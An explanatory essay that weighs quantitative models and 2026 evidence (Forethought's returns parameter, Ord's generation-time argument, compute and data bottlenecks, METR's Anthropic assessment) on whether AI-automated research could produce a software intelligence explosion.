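rate of change of S = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is the computing power for experiments and a is a constant. The exponent α reflects how much labour matters compared with experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, and β is above 0 because improvements get harder to find. S doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

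Once AI systems do all the research, better software supplies more labour, so L grows in proportion to S. If the hardware stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα−β). Progress speeds up if λα is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λα ÷ β

is above 1. This r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The reason for the threshold is easiest to see in a simple case where only labour matters and nobody duplicates work:

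| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Labour available, compared with the last | Time taken, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | the same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 0.7 times |

If r stayed at 2 and the first doubling took a year, the second would take eight and a half months and the third six. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Nobody expects this, so a realistic model needs a ceiling.

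### What a ceiling changes

Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at r₀ and software has covered a fraction x of the distance, measured in doublings, then

r = r₀ × (1 − x).

Acceleration ends when r has fallen to 1, which happens at

x = 1 − 1/r₀.

With Forethought's middle estimate of 1.2, progress stops accelerating a sixth of the way to the ceiling. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of improvement come before that point, for ceilings at different distances.

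| Starting r | Ceiling 2 away | Ceiling 6 away | Ceiling 11 away | Ceiling 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none | none | none | none |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

Forethought estimates that software efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a middle estimate of 11. In the middle case, progress accelerates until software is about 70 times as efficient, then slows over the remaining nine orders of magnitude. With Forethought's middle figures for everything else, the pace peaks only about 30% above where it started.

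The steady fall in r is a guess. Forethought says returns might worsen much earlier, perhaps because later improvements need huge experiments, or might not worsen until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

### Where the estimate of r comes from

Forethought starts from data that the research organisation Epoch AI collected on image-recognition networks. It then adjusts the figure for differences between that research and a future in which AI does all the work.

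| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency of image networks | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. Because several of these steps are rough judgements, Forethought uses a wide range for the starting value of r, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

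The last step depends on how far away the ceiling is. Forethought assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and would cover three of them before AI took over the research. If the limits were only five orders of magnitude away, r would fall twice as fast and reach about 0.7 by the time AI took over, so progress would slow from then on. A low ceiling can therefore prevent acceleration from ever starting, which gives the argument about the brain more force than the point that progress must end somewhere.

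### How much progress fits into a year

Forethought's forecast depends more on the initial jump in speed than on the acceleration that follows. The model begins when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the company still has the same chips for experiments. In the model's equation, the faster thinking raises the pace of software progress about 5.5-fold and the extra workers raise it another 2.8-fold, or about 15-fold in total. Surveys of researchers gave similar or higher figures. Forethought settles on a range of 2 to 32, with 8 in the middle, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements.

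It then runs the model many times with values drawn from its ranges:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Forethought thinks hardware growth supplied half of past AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone would produce four years of overall progress per year, even if the pace never rose again. Three years of progress would be roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT.

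A ceiling as low as Cannell suggests gives a different result. If it is two orders of magnitude away, r starts at 0.7, and the initial speed-up is still eightfold, then in Forethought's model software would improve tenfold in about five months, but the next threefold improvement would take another 15 months. Progress would then stall, as Cannell expects, though the short burst before that could still be hard for a government to respond to.

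Forethought calls its model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and has little confidence in the exact numbers. The model also cannot represent a wholly new kind of AI or a sudden end to progress with the current kind.

### Very fast growth and infinite growth

People who disagree about an "intelligence explosion" may mean different things by it. According to METR (2026), conflicting definitions of recursive self-improvement have caused a lot of confusion. There are three separate questions: how far software can improve, how fast it improves, and whether its growth ever resembles a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date.

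The philosopher Toby Ord examines this last possibility in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the usual equation, capability A grows at a rate of k × A^q. If q is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. Forethought's middle figures imply a q of 1.05 before it adds the ceiling. Ord objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, when an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the time needed to build a successor the generation time.

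Suppose that each generation takes at least a month. Even if every new system squares the capability of the last, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, only twelve generations fit into a year and the result is finite. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by some date only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grow past any total, so they shrink too slowly.
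2. Capability does not level off as the generations continue. It can rise by the same small amount each time.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Writing better instructions for an existing model takes seconds, but this soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a fast but steady exponential once generation times stopped falling, and then level off near a ceiling.

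This rules out very little that matters in practice. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on what happens later. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks explosive, but if the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every date.

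### Retraining and experiments

Cannell suggests that the time it takes to train each new system may slow self-improvement before the ceiling does. Forethought tested a milder version of this objection by requiring training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up, so developers have to use part of each software improvement to make training faster. If software previously had to double five times before the pace of progress doubled, it has to double six times under this requirement. No probability in the results changed by more than two percentage points.

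That reply works better against an objection to the claim that AI could make three years of progress in one year than against Cannell's objection, which was to a scenario that takes days. It also depends on developers being able to keep shortening their training runs, and Ord doubts they can do so indefinitely.

A lack of computing power for experiments is a more serious problem. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The disagreement is partly about whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Forethought's equation allows this. With α at ½, the research input is √(L × C), where L is labour and C is computing power, so 900 times as much labour has the same effect as 30 times as much of both.

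Suppose instead that the input is

2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C).

With L and C both equal to 1, the research input is also 1. Even infinite labour raises it only to 2, because the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for results. In that case, full automation would at most double the research input.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested which kind of equation better fits data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The data did not settle the question, because labour could readily replace computing power in one version of their analysis but not in another, which accounted for the growing size of leading models.

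Researchers tend to think they could adapt to having less computing power. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, they estimated that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress 40% more slowly. Extra labour could help a company choose its experiments better, run them at smaller scales and make fewer mistakes, but nobody has tested whether this would still work with hundreds of times as much labour.

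Similar bottlenecks occur within a single researcher's job. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic implied about the value of AI assistance. If code and other research work depend heavily on each other, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster to produce that rise, because researchers would have spent most of the time they saved on other tasks.

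Fixed hardware may also slow the search for new algorithms, since some of the largest past gains, such as those from switching to the transformer, were greater in larger training runs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that this might halve r and so "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. The 2025 estimate of r already includes a cut of nearly that size for fixed hardware, so halving it again would partly count the same problem twice. But with r at 1.2, even a modest further cut would put it below the threshold of 1.

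Even if software improvements alone are not enough to make progress accelerate, it could still do so later. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems could also design better chips and build more of them, although each of these feedback loops takes longer than the software one. The ceiling on software would then matter less, because computing power would no longer be fixed.

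### Data that nobody has written yet

Tom Reed's objection that many skills leave no written record applies mostly to the wider economy. Forethought expects data to cause two narrower problems inside an AI company.

An AI system can match human researchers partly because it has read millions of explanations of current methods. If it invents a replacement for the transformer, no such explanations will exist. AI systems learn poorly from a handful of papers, so the system may understand its invention less well than it understands the transformer. It could write many examples and tutorials for its successor, but this would take time and computing power.

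The other problem is the quality of training data. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work, but this can raise the data only to about the level of the best people. To go further, an AI has to produce better demonstrations than any person can, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. Forethought suspects that much of the measured progress in algorithms really came from better data. If so, software may improve more slowly than past trends would predict once the supply of human expertise runs out.

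Forethought replies that such problems slow every step by about the same factor, so progress still accelerates. For example, successive steps that would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months would take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months if each took 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

The reply depends on the factor staying the same. Producing data above human level might get harder with every step, for example because a more capable system's work takes more effort to check. That would lower r, and if r were only slightly above 1, a small drop would stop the acceleration.

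### Whether the loop is already too weak

In September 2026, Ramez Naam used data from AI companies to estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is comparable to r, his estimate puts r at 0.1 to 0.2, below Forethought's entire range.

Part of the evidence is that large increases in AI use at OpenAI have produced much smaller gains in useful work. In a follow-up, Naam reports that average token use per researcher there rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments grows as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens.

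Naam also doubts that large teams of AI systems will help much. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, about a century of work for one agent, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam argues that the number of agents does not show how much the additional ones contributed, and that in the clearest experiments with larger teams, each tenfold increase in size brought the same small gain or less. By contrast, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 model that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

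These figures are weaker evidence about r than they appear. The number of experiments depends on chips as well as tokens, and one well-chosen experiment may be as useful as several poor ones. Experiments with teams hold each agent's ability fixed, while self-improvement would make agents more capable as well as more numerous. Naam accepts that better data could change the estimate and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

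Other sceptics also expect returns to fall. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, compares designing machines to playing chess, where each improvement takes much more computation than the last. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows like T log T over time T. That is too slow to be called an explosion, since ten times as long brings only about 20 times as much progress.

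The comparison with chess depends on how one measures ability. Ord points out that chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Predicting how fast AI research will go requires knowing how much each improvement speeds up the next, which neither chess scale measures.

### Mahoney's logarithmic bound

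The computer scientist Matt Mahoney found a mathematical limit that applies however well the research goes. It concerns a program that rewrites itself again and again without any input from outside. K, as in Legg's theorem, is the length in bits of a program's shortest description. After n rewrites,

K(nth version) ≤ K(first version) + about log₂ n.

The proof is that anyone who has the first version and the number n can produce the nth version by running the program until it has rewritten itself n times. The first version and n therefore describe the nth version completely, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. A million rewrites add about 20 bits to that description, and a billion add about 30.

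A program can get much better at a task by improving itself while gaining almost no complexity, because complexity measures how long a program's description has to be. It doesn't include the work needed to turn that description into something useful. AlphaZero started with the rules of Go, a learning procedure and random numbers, and went from random moves to play that no person could match. If the random numbers come from a short formula, a few pages of code describe the finished player as fully as they describe the beginner, so by Mahoney's measure AlphaZero learned hardly anything.

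The bound also assumes that the program receives no outside input. A real AI research system runs experiments, reads new papers and receives data from its users, all of which can add information. Mahoney's result supports the view that a system cannot discover new facts about the world by thinking alone, but it does not limit how much faster or more skilfully a system could use what it already knows.

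### What the 2026 measurements show

AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

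The figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

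Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions another objection: growing spending on computing power seems to be driving the company's progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, though chips also run experiments and AI assistants.

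The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a much larger self-reported effect at Anthropic, where employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, but they are compatible with its main estimate. In Forethought's equation, researchers who think 12 times as fast improve software about 3.5 times as fast (√12). If software supplies half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast.

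OpenAI's figures show that much of its research still needs people. According to Naam, its models succeeded without help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row about 47% of the time, and twenty about 5% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July's results were similar to the seven-month average. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 80% of tasks that take a person three hours. In Anthropic's own data, its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on their own.

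Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress. The post quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of the year. Zvi roughly extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks.

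Nearly all of this evidence concerns how fast AI improves, not how much it can still improve. A company can double its pace with one order of magnitude of improvement left or with twelve, and an agent can fail at long tasks in either case. Even fully automating the research would not show how much improvement was left.

METR's view of the next year comes closest to evidence about the ceiling. Zvi quotes its finding that it saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would significantly slow progress for 12 months. By Forethought's figure for the old pace, a year of progress at twice that pace would multiply effective compute by about 100. If hardware still contributed about a factor of three, software would have to contribute the other factor of 30. Cannell could accept a gain of that size, because he allows for a few orders of magnitude in places. METR is not confident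 in its finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Better evidence would come from tracking how much research each doubling of efficiency takes when computing power stays the same. If the research needed rose faster and faster, the ceiling might be near, although a shortage of experiments could have the same effect. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.
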